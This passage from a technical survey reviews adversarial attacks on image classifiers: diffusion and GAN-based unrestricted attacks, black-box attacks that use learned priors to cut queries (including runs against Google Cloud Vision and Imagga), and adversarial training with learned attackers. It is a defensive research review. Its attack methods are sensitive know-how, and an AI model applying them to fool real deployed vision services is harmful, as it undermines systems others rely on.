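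| Zhao's latent search | An existing image | Thousands of generator passes and victim queries |
| AdvDiff | Noise and a class | Up to five denoising runs, with a victim gradient at every step |
| DiffAttack and ACA | A photograph | Repeated optimisation of a latent code |
| Latent Transfer Attack | A photograph | 150 steps with four surrogate gradients each |

Only the two fine-tuned GANs are learned attacks as the earlier sections use the term. The others use a trained network to limit the search but still run an optimisation for each image.

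A one-step diffusion model could in principle restore the speed. Distillation can train a network to do in one step what a diffusion model does in many. *ROAD* (2026) does this with a single loss and a single training stage, and reaches an FID of 11.03 with the large image model SDXL. It was designed to generate ordinary images, but an attacker might fine-tune such a model against a victim, as Dunn and colleagues did with BigGAN. AdvDiff's guidance would not carry over directly, because a one-step model has no intermediate steps to adjust. The model would have to learn the attack during training, where realism and attack strength conflict.

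The closest existing work covers only part of this. Baronov and colleagues distilled an iterative attack into one pass, but for time series and within a perturbation budget. *You Only Look One Step* (2025) computes gradients through diffusion sampling with fewer resources and uses those gradients to fool a ResNet-50, but it still optimises the starting noise for each image.

### Do these images lie on the natural image manifold?

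Papers often justify latent attacks with the manifold hypothesis. Natural photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values, and this part is supposed to form a smooth surface, or manifold, that a generative model has learned. Slides for *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* explicitly assume that moving along the model's manifold keeps the result photorealistic because the model learned from natural images.

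Human judgements don't support this. Workers who saw one of Song and colleagues' generated digits beside a real one picked out the generated digit 76.8% to 78.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They spotted PGD's digits more often, 87.6% to 92.9% of the time, when PGD had a perturbation budget large enough to fool the certified classifiers equally often. AdvGAN's photographs passed a similar test, but with a very small budget. People judged 19.0% of the Latent Transfer Attack's images to be original, and even for DiffAttack the figure was only 57.0%, compared with 91.5% for unaltered photographs.

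Dai and colleagues explain why a GAN's images can leave the manifold. The generator learns to draw good images from random codes, but an attack pushes the code somewhere that random sampling would rarely reach. They argue that AdvDiff avoids this problem by spreading the attack over many small steps. Its images have the lowest (best) FID among the attacks they tested, but the attack raised FID from 12.3 to 16.2, and latent search raised BigGAN's from 19.3 to 25.4, an increase of nearly a third in both cases. By this measure, AdvDiff's advantage comes mostly from starting with a better image model.

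Wang and colleagues claim to prove that AT-GAN's images follow nearly the same distribution as the original generator's if each AT-GAN image is close enough to its counterpart from the original generator. The proof mistakenly treats a small difference between two images as a small difference between two probability densities. Suppose one generator always outputs a pixel value of 0.500 and another always outputs 0.501. The images are almost identical, but the theorem measures the difference between the distributions by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite here because neither generator ever produces the other's value.

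Even if a model captured the manifold of natural images perfectly, an attack that stayed on it could still change an image's true class. Photographs of churches and of towers are both natural, and a path between them can pass only through natural images. An attack must therefore also keep the image in the intended class.

### Can automatic scores replace people?

Many automatic quality scores rely on neural networks that the attack may also fool. The Inception Score, for example, is high when an Inception classifier gives each image a confident label and the labels vary across images. Dai and colleagues found that this score depends heavily on how well the attack transfers. The untargeted version of AdvDiff fooled Inception-v3 42.7% of the time and lost 45% of its score, while the version aimed at one label fooled it 14.9% of the time and lost 10%. Part of that difference may reflect worse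 images, but the score can't separate worse images from a fooled classifier. It is equally unclear how much of BigGAN's fall from 70 to 12 reflects worse images.

Attacks rank differently depending on how their images are compared with the originals. DiffAttack has a worse PSNR than all three pixel attacks in the table, yet people found its images by far the hardest to detect. Its LPIPS is consistent with people's judgments, but the Latent Transfer Attack also has a much better LPIPS than GI-FGSM, even though people judged images from those two attacks to be original almost equally often. The scores can also be hard to reproduce. Dai and colleagues report an LPIPS of 0.72 for AutoAttack with a budget of 8, while an earlier comparison reported 0.175 for PGD with a budget of 16. AutoAttack's changes can't be that much more visible at half the budget, so the two papers probably computed LPIPS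 differently.

None of these scores measures whether the image still shows its intended class. A second classifier could check this, and Song and colleagues' transfer test suggests that it would accept most valid digits. But it would reject the valid images that fool both classifiers, which are the most dangerous, and it might accept some images that people would reject.

People also find some datasets hard to label. Song and colleagues chose digits and faces because workers can label them easily, and avoided CIFAR-10 because its images were too ambiguous. ImageNet would be harder, with 1,000 classes that include many similar dog breeds. In the Latent Transfer Attack user study, participants saw ImageNet photographs but judged only whether they looked modified, which doesn't establish whether people would still assign them the correct class.

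People can check a random sample of an attack's images instead of all of them. If 85% of the images keep their class, a sample of 500 would be enough to estimate that share to within about three percentage points. With five votes per image, this takes 2,500 quick judgements, fewer than the 10,000 images that Song and colleagues had people label for each certified classifier.

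## How do learned priors reduce the queries an attacker needs?

Zhao, Dua and Singh's latent search needed only the victim model's outputs, but it could use thousands of queries on one input. Real attackers can often make far fewer, because a commercial service can charge for queries, limit them or watch for suspicious ones. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding* (Huang and Zhang, 2019) limited its attack on Google Cloud Vision to 500 queries per image because of the cost. A learned prior is a model that the attacker trains beforehand to steer the search towards promising changes.

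The attacks below need the victim's scores, not just its label. A small change to a photograph usually changes the scores slightly but not the label, so an attacker learns much less per query from a victim that returns only labels. These attacks use each answer to help choose the next query, whereas NAT used several queries per image only to try one finished perturbation after another.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

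An attacker who sees a model's scores can measure the slope for each input value by changing that value slightly. In the earlier linear example, with weights 2, −1 and 0.5, raising the first value by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, so the slope is 2. Repeating this for the other two values gives the full gradient. An attack called ZOO does this for photographs, using two queries for each pixel value. A 299 by 299 colour photograph has 268,203 values, so one full gradient would take 536,406 queries.

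It is cheaper to change all the values at once. The attacker picks a random pattern u of length 1, adds a small multiple β of it to the image, and computes

slope along u = (L(x + βu) − L(x)) / β

Multiplying a pattern u by the slope along it gives a very rough estimate of the gradient, and combining several patterns improves the estimate. The cosine between the estimate and the true gradient measures the estimate's quality, and a cosine of 0 means the estimate is useless.

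Suppose the attacker probes q random directions at right angles to each other, in a space of d dimensions. The squared cosine is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies along those q directions. Over a full set of d directions the shares add up to 1, and no direction is favoured, so each gets 1/d on average:

expected squared cosine = q / d

With 100 directions and 268,203 values, the ratio is 0.00037 and the typical cosine is about 0.02. If the attacker instead searches a latent code of 1,000 numbers, which a decoder turns into a perturbation, 100 directions give a ratio of 0.1 and a typical cosine of about 0.32.

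### What the smaller space has to contain

The second cosine only compares directions within the latent space and doesn't measure whether any of them fools the victim. Suppose the decoder is linear, preserves lengths, and can reach directions that hold a share s of the gradient's squared length. The expected squared cosine in the full image space is then s · q/k, where k is the size of the code. A randomly chosen 1,000-dimensional space holds on average 1,000/268,203, or 0.37%, of the gradient's squared length, so the gain over probing pixels disappears. If the space holds 10%, the typical cosine is 0.1, five times what probing pixels gives.

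The latent space has to be small but still cover much of what the victim model is sensitive to. *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (2020) uses a surrogate model to choose search directions, picking the input changes that most affect the surrogate's intermediate features. It finds that these directions can beat generic smooth patterns if the surrogate is close enough to the victim.

### AutoZOOM

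*AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) uses an autoencoder trained only to compress and rebuild ordinary images. The attack searches for a short code, which the decoder expands into a perturbation. On ImageNet the code is 1.15% of the image's size, or about 3,000 numbers. The attack uses one random probe per step until it first succeeds. It penalises the squared length of the perturbation instead of setting a fixed budget for it.

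They made 50 targeted attacks on Inception-v3:

| Attack | Success | Mean queries to first success |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO with simple resizing | 76% | 2,226,405 |
| ZOO with the autoencoder | 92% | 1,588,920 |
| AutoZOOM with simple resizing | 100% | 14,229 |
| AutoZOOM with the autoencoder | 100% | 13,525 |

All four methods search a space of the same reduced size, so most of the saving comes from probing random directions instead of one value at a time. The smaller space also matters, since AutoZOOM did not succeed within 200,000 queries when it searched the full image. The learned autoencoder adds little, because simple resizing, which stretches a small perturbation to full size without training, took only 5% more queries. The autoencoder helped more on CIFAR-10, where it cut the mean from 624 queries to 259 in one setting.

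### TREMBA

An autoencoder that rebuilds photographs has no reason to learn what fools classifiers. Huang and Zhang's attack, TREMBA, trains the encoder and decoder to fool a surrogate instead:

- The encoder E shrinks the photograph x to a code z, and the decoder D turns the code into the perturbation ε · tanh(D(z)), which always stays within the budget.
- Training lowers the true label's score on the surrogate until another label leads by 200 points, far beyond where AdvGAN's loss stops.
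- To attack a new photograph, TREMBA starts from z = E(x) and sends the result to the victim. If that works, the attack has cost one query.
- Otherwise it draws 20 codes near z, queries the victim on each, and moves z towards the codes with lower loss. It repeats this until the victim gives a wrong label or the queries run out.

The last step is a natural evolution strategy (NES), which can also search the pixels directly. Based on the layer sizes, the code for a 224 by 224 photograph has 1,568 numbers, about one for every 96 pixel values.

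Huang and Zhang trained TREMBA against four ImageNet classifiers together and attacked four others, with a budget of 8 and a limit of 50,000 queries. The targeted attacks aimed for "tench", a kind of fish. These are averages over the four victims:

| Attack | Queries, any wrong label | Queries, "tench" | Success, "tench" |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES on pixels | 1,072 | 12,379 | 95.5% |
| NES on pixels, starting from a surrogate's PGD perturbation | 710 | 8,398 | 96.7% |
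| Same start, with the surrogate's gradient guiding the probes | 457 | 6,471 | 94.5% |
| AutoZOOM | 4,430 | 39,298 | 27.8% |
| TREMBA | 126 | 1,098 | 98.1% |

These query counts include the queries used in failed attacks, up to 50,000 each, so AutoZOOM's figures look worse than a plain average would. Without the queries from failed attacks, AutoZOOM's figure in the first column is still roughly 2,000 queries per success, about twice as many as NES needed without any compression.

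Another test separates the effect of the code's size from that of its content. When Huang and Zhang shrank AutoZOOM's code to 512 numbers, its success rate at causing any wrong label fell from about 95% to between 64% and 72%, although a smaller code should have helped if only dimension mattered. TREMBA's advantage therefore comes largely from the patterns its decoder has learned to produce. Its perturbations for "tench" contain something like fish scales, and other targeted generators also produce parts of their target.

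In *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, TREMBA generally needed fewer queries than the other attacks on both MNIST and ImageNet. The paper says TREMBA also generally succeeds more often, but on two of the three MNIST classifiers its success rate was slightly below that of NES with a starting point from a surrogate model.

On Google Cloud Vision, with a perturbation budget of about 13, TREMBA changed the top label for nine of ten images, using 8 queries on average. NES, which searches directly over pixels, changed it for seven.

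### AdvFlow

Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2020), in *AdvFlow*, use a normalising flow, a network that turns an image into a code resembling random noise and can turn that code back into exactly the same image. They train it on clean images, without a classifier, to assign such images high probability. The attack converts the photograph into its code, tries 20 nearby codes, projects the resulting images back to within the perturbation budget, queries the victim with them, and shifts the search towards the codes that worked best.

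A flow is reversible, so its code must be as large as its input. A smaller search space therefore can't explain any query savings on CIFAR-10, where AdvFlow searches 3,072 numbers to perturb an image of 3,072 values. On ImageNet, AdvFlow does search a smaller space, because it works on a 64 by 64 copy of the image and enlarges the resulting perturbation. The flow itself contributes by making neighbouring pixels change together, so the perturbation follows the shapes in the photograph.

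The table compares it with NATTACK, which uses the same kind of search with independent noise on each pixel. The budget is 8 and the limit is 10,000 queries.

| Victim | NATTACK, success | NATTACK, mean queries | AdvFlow, success | AdvFlow, mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 100% | 238 | 99.4% | 949 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 39.0% | 875 | 41.2% | 422 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, undefended | 99.5% | 604 | 95.6% | 1,501 |
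| ImageNet ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 34.0% | 2,171 | 57.2% | 382 |

The clean-image prior increases the number of queries needed against undefended classifiers but reduces it against hardened ones. This may be because adversarial training makes a classifier much less sensitive to fine noise and more dependent on shapes. The mean query counts include only images on which every attack in the comparison succeeded, which tend to be the easy ones. Against the hardened CIFAR-10 classifier, AdvFlow averaged 422 queries on those images but 924 across all its successful attacks.

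Dolatabadi and colleagues also ran AdvFlow with random weights in the flow. On three undefended ImageNet classifiers, the untrained flow needed 300 to 375 queries and the trained one needed 1,239 to 1,516, though the two were tested on slightly different sets of images. Training the flow raised the number of queries about fourfold and lowered the success rate on all three classifiers. They didn't run this comparison on defended ImageNet classifiers, so it is unclear whether the query savings there come from what the flow learned or from its structure.

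Training makes the flow's adversarial images harder to detect. On CIFAR-10, a detector scored 98.0% at separating NATTACK's images from ordinary ones, where 50% is guessing. The score was 99.5% for the untrained flow's images and 66.9% for the trained flow's. The difference was much smaller on images of house numbers.

### CG-Attack

TREMBA's decoder stays fixed during the attack, so the attack can't correct anything the decoder learned wrongly from the surrogate. In *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020) transfer only part of what they learn. Their method, CG-Attack, uses a flow that takes the photograph as an extra input and turns random noise into perturbations for it.

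Training compares the flow's perturbations with a target distribution in which a perturbation is more likely the lower its attack loss on the surrogates:

probability of δ given x ∝ exp(−λ · L(δ, x))

This loss is zero once the perturbation fools the surrogate, so all successful perturbations are equally likely. Training uses randomly sampled perturbations, so a large collection of adversarial examples need not be computed first.

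During the attack, CG-Attack keeps the flow's mapping from noise to perturbations fixed but adjusts the centre and spread of the noise. It draws a batch of perturbations, queries the victim with them, and shifts the noise towards the draws that did best. This assumes that nearly the same mapping works for different classifiers, and that the main difference between them is which part of the noise works. It also uses only coarse patterns, which reduces the number of dimensions to search.

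CG-Attack succeeded at least 99.9% of the time against four CIFAR-10 victim models, with a median of one query, under a perturbation budget of 8 and a limit of 10,000 queries. At least half the images therefore needed no search, so the median reflects ordinary transfer from three surrogates trained on the same data. The search matters more when the attacker wants a specific label. When that label was "airplane", the median was between 421 and 621 queries.

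In the CG-Attack paper's ImageNet tests, with a perturbation budget of about 13, CG-Attack needed a mean of 77 to 210 queries and TREMBA needed 196 to 332. But Huang and Zhang, who introduced TREMBA, had reported 8 to 27 queries for it at that budget. They attacked different classifiers and used four surrogates instead of three, which may explain part of the difference. The ImageNet ranking is therefore uncertain, since TREMBA would be ahead if each method were judged by the results in its own paper.

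### When the surrogate is unlike the victim

Feng and colleagues also trained surrogates on different CIFAR-10 images from the victim's, and then on entirely different classes. SignHunter, which estimates only the sign of each gradient entry and uses no surrogate or training, shows what a prior has to beat. The table gives mean queries per successful attack, averaged over four victims:

| Attack | Surrogates share the victim's training images | Same classes, other images | Other classes |
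|---|---|---|---|
| SignHunter, no prior | 189 | 162 | 149 |
| AdvFlow | 951 | 1,020 | 1,016 |
| TREMBA | 114 | 184 | 190 |
| CG-Attack | 53 | 100 | 121 |

TREMBA needs far fewer queries than SignHunter when the training images match, but more when they differ. With other classes it also succeeds less often, 92.8% of the time against 99.5%. CG-Attack still needs fewer queries than SignHunter, but the reduction shrinks from 72% to 19%. The victim models in the last two columns were trained on only half the data, which may be why SignHunter needs fewer queries there.

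AdvFlow learns from clean images and uses no surrogate model, so only the images can be mismatched. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained its flow on CIFAR-100, which has similar images but different classes, and attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers. The success rate fell by at most about two percentage points, but the mean number of queries against the undefended classifier rose from 950 to 1,198.

A prior can also make an attack less effective than having no prior. On MNIST, Huang and Zhang tested an attack that uses a surrogate's gradient to guide its random probes. Against a classifier with the same architecture as the surrogate but different weights, it succeeded 68.5% of the time, compared with 97.9% for NES on pixels. Against a different architecture, the rates were 39.9% and 90.3%. A gradient describes the surrogate at a single point, and when it is wrong, following it wastes queries that would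 be better used on random probes.

### Defended victims

Feng and colleagues attacked two adversarially trained classifiers, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, with the same budgets and query limit as before:

| Attack | Surrogate | Success, CIFAR-10 | Mean queries, CIFAR-10 | Success, ImageNet | Mean queries, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES on pixels | none | 13.2% | 5,682 | 10.3% | 7,745 |
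| AdvFlow | none | 36.8% | 2,386 | 32.7% | 4,953 |
| TREMBA | hardened | 56.2% | 1,242 | 51.3% | 3,952 |
| SignHunter | none | 58.1% | 986 | 60.1% | 1,585 |
| CG-Attack | ordinary | 58.5% | 790 | 63.3% | 1,374 |
| CG-Attack | hardened | 64.3% | 606 | 72.1% | 1,305 |

TREMBA does worse than SignHunter on both victims, even though its surrogate is hardened too. Huang and Zhang's tests on defended victims didn't include SignHunter, and TREMBA looked much stronger in them, with 49.6% success on a hardened ImageNet classifier against 38.8% for the next best attack. With ordinary surrogates, CG-Attack is only slightly ahead of SignHunter. Switching to a hardened surrogate adds six to nine points, so much of the benefit depends on guessing how the victim's owner defended it.

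Commercial services are a harder test, because the attacker knows neither the classes nor the training data. On Imagga, a service that tags photographs, CG-Attack removed the original top three labels for 17 of 20 images within 500 queries. SimBA, which needs no surrogate, did so for 14, TREMBA for 13 and SignHunter for 10. With so few images, all but the largest of these differences may be due to chance.

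### Learning from earlier attacks

TREMBA, AdvFlow and CG-Attack start afresh on each photograph. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning*, point out that an attacker who has already fooled the victim on some photographs should find it easier to do so on the next. Their method, MCG, treats each photograph as a task and uses meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt to a new task with a little further training.

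MCG first trains a generator against a surrogate model, using many photographs. During the attack, it adjusts the surrogate to match the victim's outputs on earlier queries. It then adjusts the generator against the updated surrogate, using the current photograph and a few past attacks. The generator's output serves as the starting point for a random search, or as the distribution that another query attack samples from. AdvGAN's dynamic distillation also refits a surrogate, but MCG is designed to work with far less feedback. Yin and colleagues report that MCG substantially improves the attacks they combined it with.

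Query averages are harder to interpret if the attack improves with experience. The mean over 1,000 photographs will then be lower than the mean over the first ten, and an attacker with only one photograph to alter gets none of that benefit. An update to the victim model could also make what the attack learned from earlier photographs misleading.

*GreedyPixel* (2025), which describes a greedy black-box attack, cites two further learned attacks from 2024. DifAttack, by Liu and colleagues, searches a "disentangled" feature space, which separates the features that fool classifiers from those that determine how the image looks. The other attack uses a conditional diffusion model.

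### The training that query counts leave out

Huang and Zhang trained each TREMBA generator for 500 passes through 49,000 photographs, against four surrogates at once. This required 24.5 million altered photographs and 98 million surrogate gradients. When the target label is "tench", TREMBA needs about 11,300 fewer queries per photograph than NES on pixels. If all the networks were equally large, so that each gradient took as much computation as three queries, TREMBA would use less computation overall only after about 26,000 photographs, not counting the generator's own computation. For attacks that accept any wrong label, it would take about 310,000 photographs.

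Limiting queries often matters more to an attacker than limiting computation. An attacker can compute millions of gradients unnoticed on private hardware, while the victim's owner can see every query, so heavy training may be worthwhile even for a handful of images. TREMBA needs more training when there are several target labels, because each label requires its own generator.

AdvFlow's training is easier to reuse because its flow doesn't depend on any classifier. Once trained with 350 passes through the clean images, the same flow can be used against every victim that handles similar images. MCG does some of its training during the attack, repeatedly updating two networks as it queries the victim.

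Tuning an attack can also take queries that the reported counts leave out. Huang and Zhang tuned the learning rate of every attack they compared, and the best values for TREMBA ranged from 0.3 to 5 depending on the task. A real attacker would have to tune on a surrogate, whose best settings may not work on the victim, or use extra queries to tune on the victim itself.

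## Can a learned attacker train a more robust classifier?

The attacks described so far train a generator against a fixed classifier. A defender can train both networks, using the generator's adversarial examples to make the classifier more robust. Adversarial training already uses examples from PGD this way, but PGD's repeated gradient steps take up most of the training time, while a generator needs only one pass. However, classifiers trained against a generator that takes only the image as input have mostly been easier to fool than PGD-trained ones. Learned attackers have worked better when they still used the classifier's gradient, though the most thoroughly tested gains are small.

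### The min-max problem

Adversarial training looks for classifier weights w that keep the loss low under the worst perturbation of each image:

min over w of the average of [max over δ of L(f_w(x + δ), y)]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. PGD training approximates the inner maximum separately for every image in every batch. A learned attacker replaces that search with a generator, whose weights θ serve all images:

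min over w, max over θ of the average of L(f_w(x + g_θ(x)), y)

The amortisation gap does more harm in training than in an attack, because training minimises the loss on the generator's images, which is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Suppose this loss falls from 2.0 to 0.1 while another perturbation within the budget still produces a loss of 5.0. Training looks successful, but the classifier has only learned to handle this generator's patterns. PGD also gives a lower bound, but it runs a new search against the current classifier, so it is harder to lower PGD's loss without also lowering the true maximum.

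Hu and Tan's malware detector learned to catch all of MalGAN's examples but then missed those of a retrained MalGAN. *Machine vs Machine* (2017), which treats an attack network and a classifier as players in a zero-sum game, explains that a defence can also fail against an earlier attack. This can happen after several rounds of attack and retraining, even if the defence works well against the latest attack.

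### One round of training

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, trained a classifier against three learned attackers. Their "naive" attacker is an ordinary generator that sees only the image. Their gradient attacker also receives the classifier's gradient at that image. One round with the gradient attacker goes as follows:

- Run the classifier forward and backward on the original images to get the gradient.
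- Feed the images and gradients to the attacker, which outputs the perturbations.
- Run the classifier on the altered images and compute the loss.
- Send the loss backward through both networks, then change the attacker's weights to raise the loss and the classifier's weights to lower it.

The two-step attacker runs the same network twice, with a fresh gradient for the second run. PGD training with ten steps needs a forward and a backward pass for each step, plus one of each to update the classifier. The times below are for one pass through CIFAR-10 on a single graphics card:

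| Training method | Forward and backward passes through the classifier | Runs of the attacker network | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 of each | 0 | 106.5 |
| Naive attacker | 1 of each | 1 | 293.7 |
| Gradient attacker | 2 of each | 1 | 617.5 |
| Two-step attacker | 3 of each | 2 | 805.1 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 11 of each | 0 | 1,310.8 |

The gradient attacker was only 2.1 times as fast as PGD, although it should be 5.5 times as fast based on classifier passes alone. The attacker network takes a lot of computation to run and train because it works at full image resolution with up to 256 channels. Wong, Rice and Kolter's method, which trains on FGSM examples with a random start, also needs only two forward and two backward passes and has no extra network to train. It is therefore harder to beat on speed than ten-step PGD.

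Training a classifier against a generator can take more passes than training it against PGD, because the generator has to adapt each time the classifier changes. On each batch, Wang and Yu trained their generator for five gradient steps per classifier update, or 25 on MNIST. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through both networks.

### Generators that produce the perturbation

The Generative Adversarial Trainer of Lee, Han and Lee (2017) is an early method for training a classifier against a learned attacker. According to *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (Baytaş and Deb, 2021), its generator takes the classifier's gradient as input and replaces the sign function in FGSM. A penalty on the perturbation's overall length keeps it small, and the classifier trains on both the altered and original images. Wang and Yu point out that the two networks optimise related but different objectives,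 so the method doesn't solve a single min-max problem. The generator's updates are also more complicated because its gradient input depends on the classifier's weights.

Wang and Yu's own generator sees only the image, and both networks share one objective, the loss on original images plus the loss on altered ones. They tested the resulting classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, using PGD with ten steps:

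| Training, wide ResNet | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.69% | 62.36% | 1.08% |
| PGD | 83.50% | 67.92% | 60.15% |
| Generator | 91.32% | 73.77% | 49.55% |

Training against the generator lowers accuracy on ordinary images much less and gives the best result against FGSM, but the resulting classifier is about 11 points weaker against PGD. The results for a smaller ResNet are less clear. In the published table, the generator-trained version is ahead under PGD, 44.28% to 41.16%, but according to the text, the PGD-trained one did best. In another experiment in the same paper, a classifier trained with the same generator design kept only 33.38% accuracy.

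Wang and Yu then trained new generators against the finished small classifiers. One had the same architecture as the generator used in training, and it cut the accuracy of the classifier trained against that generator from 91.08% to 53.68%. So training against one generator didn't protect the classifier from another of the same design. The best of four generators cut the PGD-trained classifier's accuracy only from 75.30% to 70.15%.

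The main claim for this method concerns transferred attacks, where the results depend on the classifier's size. Generator-trained and PGD-trained classifiers were both least accurate against attacks built on a copy trained in the same way. Against those attacks, the small generator-trained classifier was 66.74% accurate and the small PGD-trained one 55.72%. With the wide ResNet, PGD training did better, with 68.82% accuracy compared with 62.71% for generator training.

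The classifier that Jiang and colleagues trained against their naive attacker gained essentially no robustness to PGD. It was right on 94.53% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images but only 0.01% of images altered by 20 steps of PGD. Adding the gradient to the attacker's input raised accuracy under the same attack to 51.17%, and the two-step attacker raised it to 54.32%.

In these successful runs, the learned attacker was almost as strong as PGD. The classifier trained with the two-step attacker had 52.71% accuracy against that attacker and 52.12% against 100 steps of PGD. It therefore could hardly resist its attacker without also resisting PGD.

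Baytaş and Deb disagree that a generator needs the gradient. They argue that a generator conditioned on an image, or on its gradient, can overfit to one subtle perturbation around that image. Their generator takes only random noise as input and learns to push the classifier's features for altered images away from those for the originals. The classifier learns to bring the two sets of features together while still labelling images correctly. They report robustness comparable to both PGD-based and generator-based training. Part of the benefit could come from training the classifier to keep its features stable, which is a defence in itself, rather than from the quality of the generator's attack.

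### Learning PGD's update rule or its settings

A learned attacker can also keep PGD's loop and replace only the sign rule. *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (Xiong and Hsieh, 2020) replaces it with a recurrent network that has only 120 weights and trains together with the classifier. Yang and colleagues later used a similar learned optimiser for attacks.

The attack network has no constant terms (biases). Near a peak of the loss, the gradient approaches zero and the attack should stop moving, but a network with biases would keep taking steps of a fixed size and push the image off the peak. The training objective adds up the loss after every step, with more weight on later steps, so the network learns to find strong perturbations early.

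When Xiong and Hsieh replaced PGD with a learned attack rule in adversarial training, the lowest accuracy of a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 under any of their attacks rose from 40.75% to 42.89%. With TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises changes in the classifier's output under attack, the learned rule raised the lowest accuracy from 45.94% to 47.23%. Training with the learned rule took 2.2 to 2.3 times as long in both cases. They didn't compare it with ordinary training given roughly twice as many PGD steps, which would have taken about as long.

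They tested an earlier generator-based method, L2LDA, using its public code. Its convolutional generator has 500,944 weights and builds the perturbation over several runs. Training with L2LDA took 16 times as long per pass through the data as PGD training and produced a less robust classifier, with a lowest accuracy of 34.27%.

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *LAS-AT*, leave PGD's update rule alone and learn its settings. A "strategy network" looks at each image and chooses a perturbation budget from 3 to 15, a step size from 1 to 6 and between 3 and 15 steps. PGD then runs with those settings. Nobody can differentiate through a choice such as the number of steps, so the strategy network learns by trial and error. It samples settings, gets a score, and makes high-scoring choices more likely. The score is

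adversarial loss − 2 · (loss under standard PGD after one update) − 4 · (loss on the original images after one update)

The adversarial loss rewards settings that fool the current classifier. The other two terms measure whether the classifier improves after one training step on the resulting images. A strong attack therefore scores well only if training on it helps, which addresses the weakness of a pure contest between attacker and classifier. In an ablation on a ResNet-18, adding the two terms raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.06% to 49.89%.

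The strategy network chose budgets across the whole range at the start of training and mostly large ones near the end. The tests use a budget of 8, so part of the benefit may come simply from training on larger changes than the test allows. Jia and colleagues partly addressed this by running random search and two automatic search methods over the same ranges, and their network did better than all three.

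### Strong attacks and fair baselines

Each row of the next table gives the accuracy left by the strongest attack in that comparison:

| Learned attacker | Data | Strongest attack | PGD training | Learned attacker | Training time compared with PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Yu, generator | CIFAR-10 | PGD, 10 steps | 60.15% | 49.55% | not reported |
| Jiang and colleagues, gradient attacker | CIFAR-100 | PGD, 100 steps | 22.06% | 26.69% | 0.46 times |
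| Jiang and colleagues, two-step attacker | CIFAR-100 | PGD, 100 steps | 22.06% | 29.75% | 0.61 times |
| Xiong and Hsieh, update rule | CIFAR-10 | PGD, 100 steps | 40.75% | 42.89% | 2.2 times |
| Jia and colleagues, PGD settings | CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 51.69% | 53.58% | 1.4 times, on a smaller network |

Only Jia and colleagues used AutoAttack, and in their results it reversed a ranking made with PGD. GAIRAT, an adversarial training method that gives some images more weight than others, looked about four points more robust than ordinary PGD training under 50 steps of PGD (58.74% to 54.88%), but was 11 points less robust under AutoAttack (40.30% to 51.69%). A lead of one or two points under PGD is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is more robust.

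None of these comparisons gave PGD training the same computation as the learned attacker. The gradient and two-step attackers come closest to a clear win because they took less time than PGD training and scored higher, but the baseline they were compared with was weak. Jia and colleagues stopped PGD training early, before the classifier overfit to its training images. On the same network design, with almost the same budget, their classifier kept 31.69% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 31.03% for the classifier trained with the two-step attacker. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 55.08% and 54.32%. Early stopping alone may have improved robustness as much as the learned attacker did, though the two papers ran PGD with different step sizes, and the two-step attacker might have gained from early stopping too.

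Jiang and colleagues report a much larger gain with adversarial interpolation training, which alters both the image and its label. Their gradient attacker raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 61.69% to 73.46% under 100 steps of the Carlini–Wagner attack. The higher figure is hard to believe, and accuracy would probably be much lower under AutoAttack. According to Jia and colleagues, the best AutoAttack result on the public leaderboard for classifiers trained without extra data was 57.20%, years later and with a larger network.

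That leaderboard entry, by Gowal and colleagues, came from a study of model size, weight averaging and other training choices, and didn't use a learned attacker. With the same network design, the strategy network reached 57.61%, which was 0.41 points higher. It was combined with adversarial weight perturbation, which also disturbs the classifier's weights during training. So at that time, learned settings could slightly improve the strongest recipe, but its strength came from other training choices. The adversarially trained defence in the 2026 transfer benchmark doesn't use a learned attacker either.

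### Why the training goes wrong

**The generator falls behind.** Wang and Yu gave their generator extra steps because the classifier otherwise tended to overpower it. They also added a penalty to the classifier's loss:

(0.01 / 2) · ‖gradient of the objective with respect to the generator's weights‖²

The penalty discourages classifier updates that the generator could easily undo with its next step. The penalized gradient is zero at an equilibrium, so the penalty doesn't change which solutions are possible.

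A stronger generator didn't produce a more robust classifier. Against a fixed, undefended classifier, a generator that saw the image reduced accuracy to 6.08%, while one that saw only random noise reduced it to 45.27%. But when each generator was trained together with a classifier, the classifier trained with the first had 33.38% accuracy under PGD attack, and the one trained with the second had 35.16%. Either the classifier adapted faster than both generators, or most of the benefit came from training on any varied, roughly adversarial noise.

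**Each network keeps adjusting to the other.** Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with the function xy, which one player tries to reduce by changing x and the other tries to increase by changing y. The only equilibrium is (0, 0). From (1, 0) with a step size of 0.1, simultaneous gradient steps lead to (1, 0.1) and then (0.99, 0.2). The players circle the equilibrium and, with any finite step size, slowly drift outward.

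If y must stay between −1 and 1 and its player always finds the best value, the payoff is |x|, and gradient steps take x almost straight to zero. PGD training is closer to this case because it solves the attacker's problem again for every batch, while a generator changes only slightly from batch to batch.

**The gradient stops being informative.** This failure, known as gradient masking, is familiar from training on FGSM examples. Suppose an image has a loss of 0.1 when unaltered, 3.0 when its pixels move by 4 levels and 0.2 when they move by 8. FGSM jumps straight to 8 and barely raises the loss, while PGD takes smaller steps and finds the mistake at 4. A classifier can learn this pattern because training lowers the loss only at the end of the jump.

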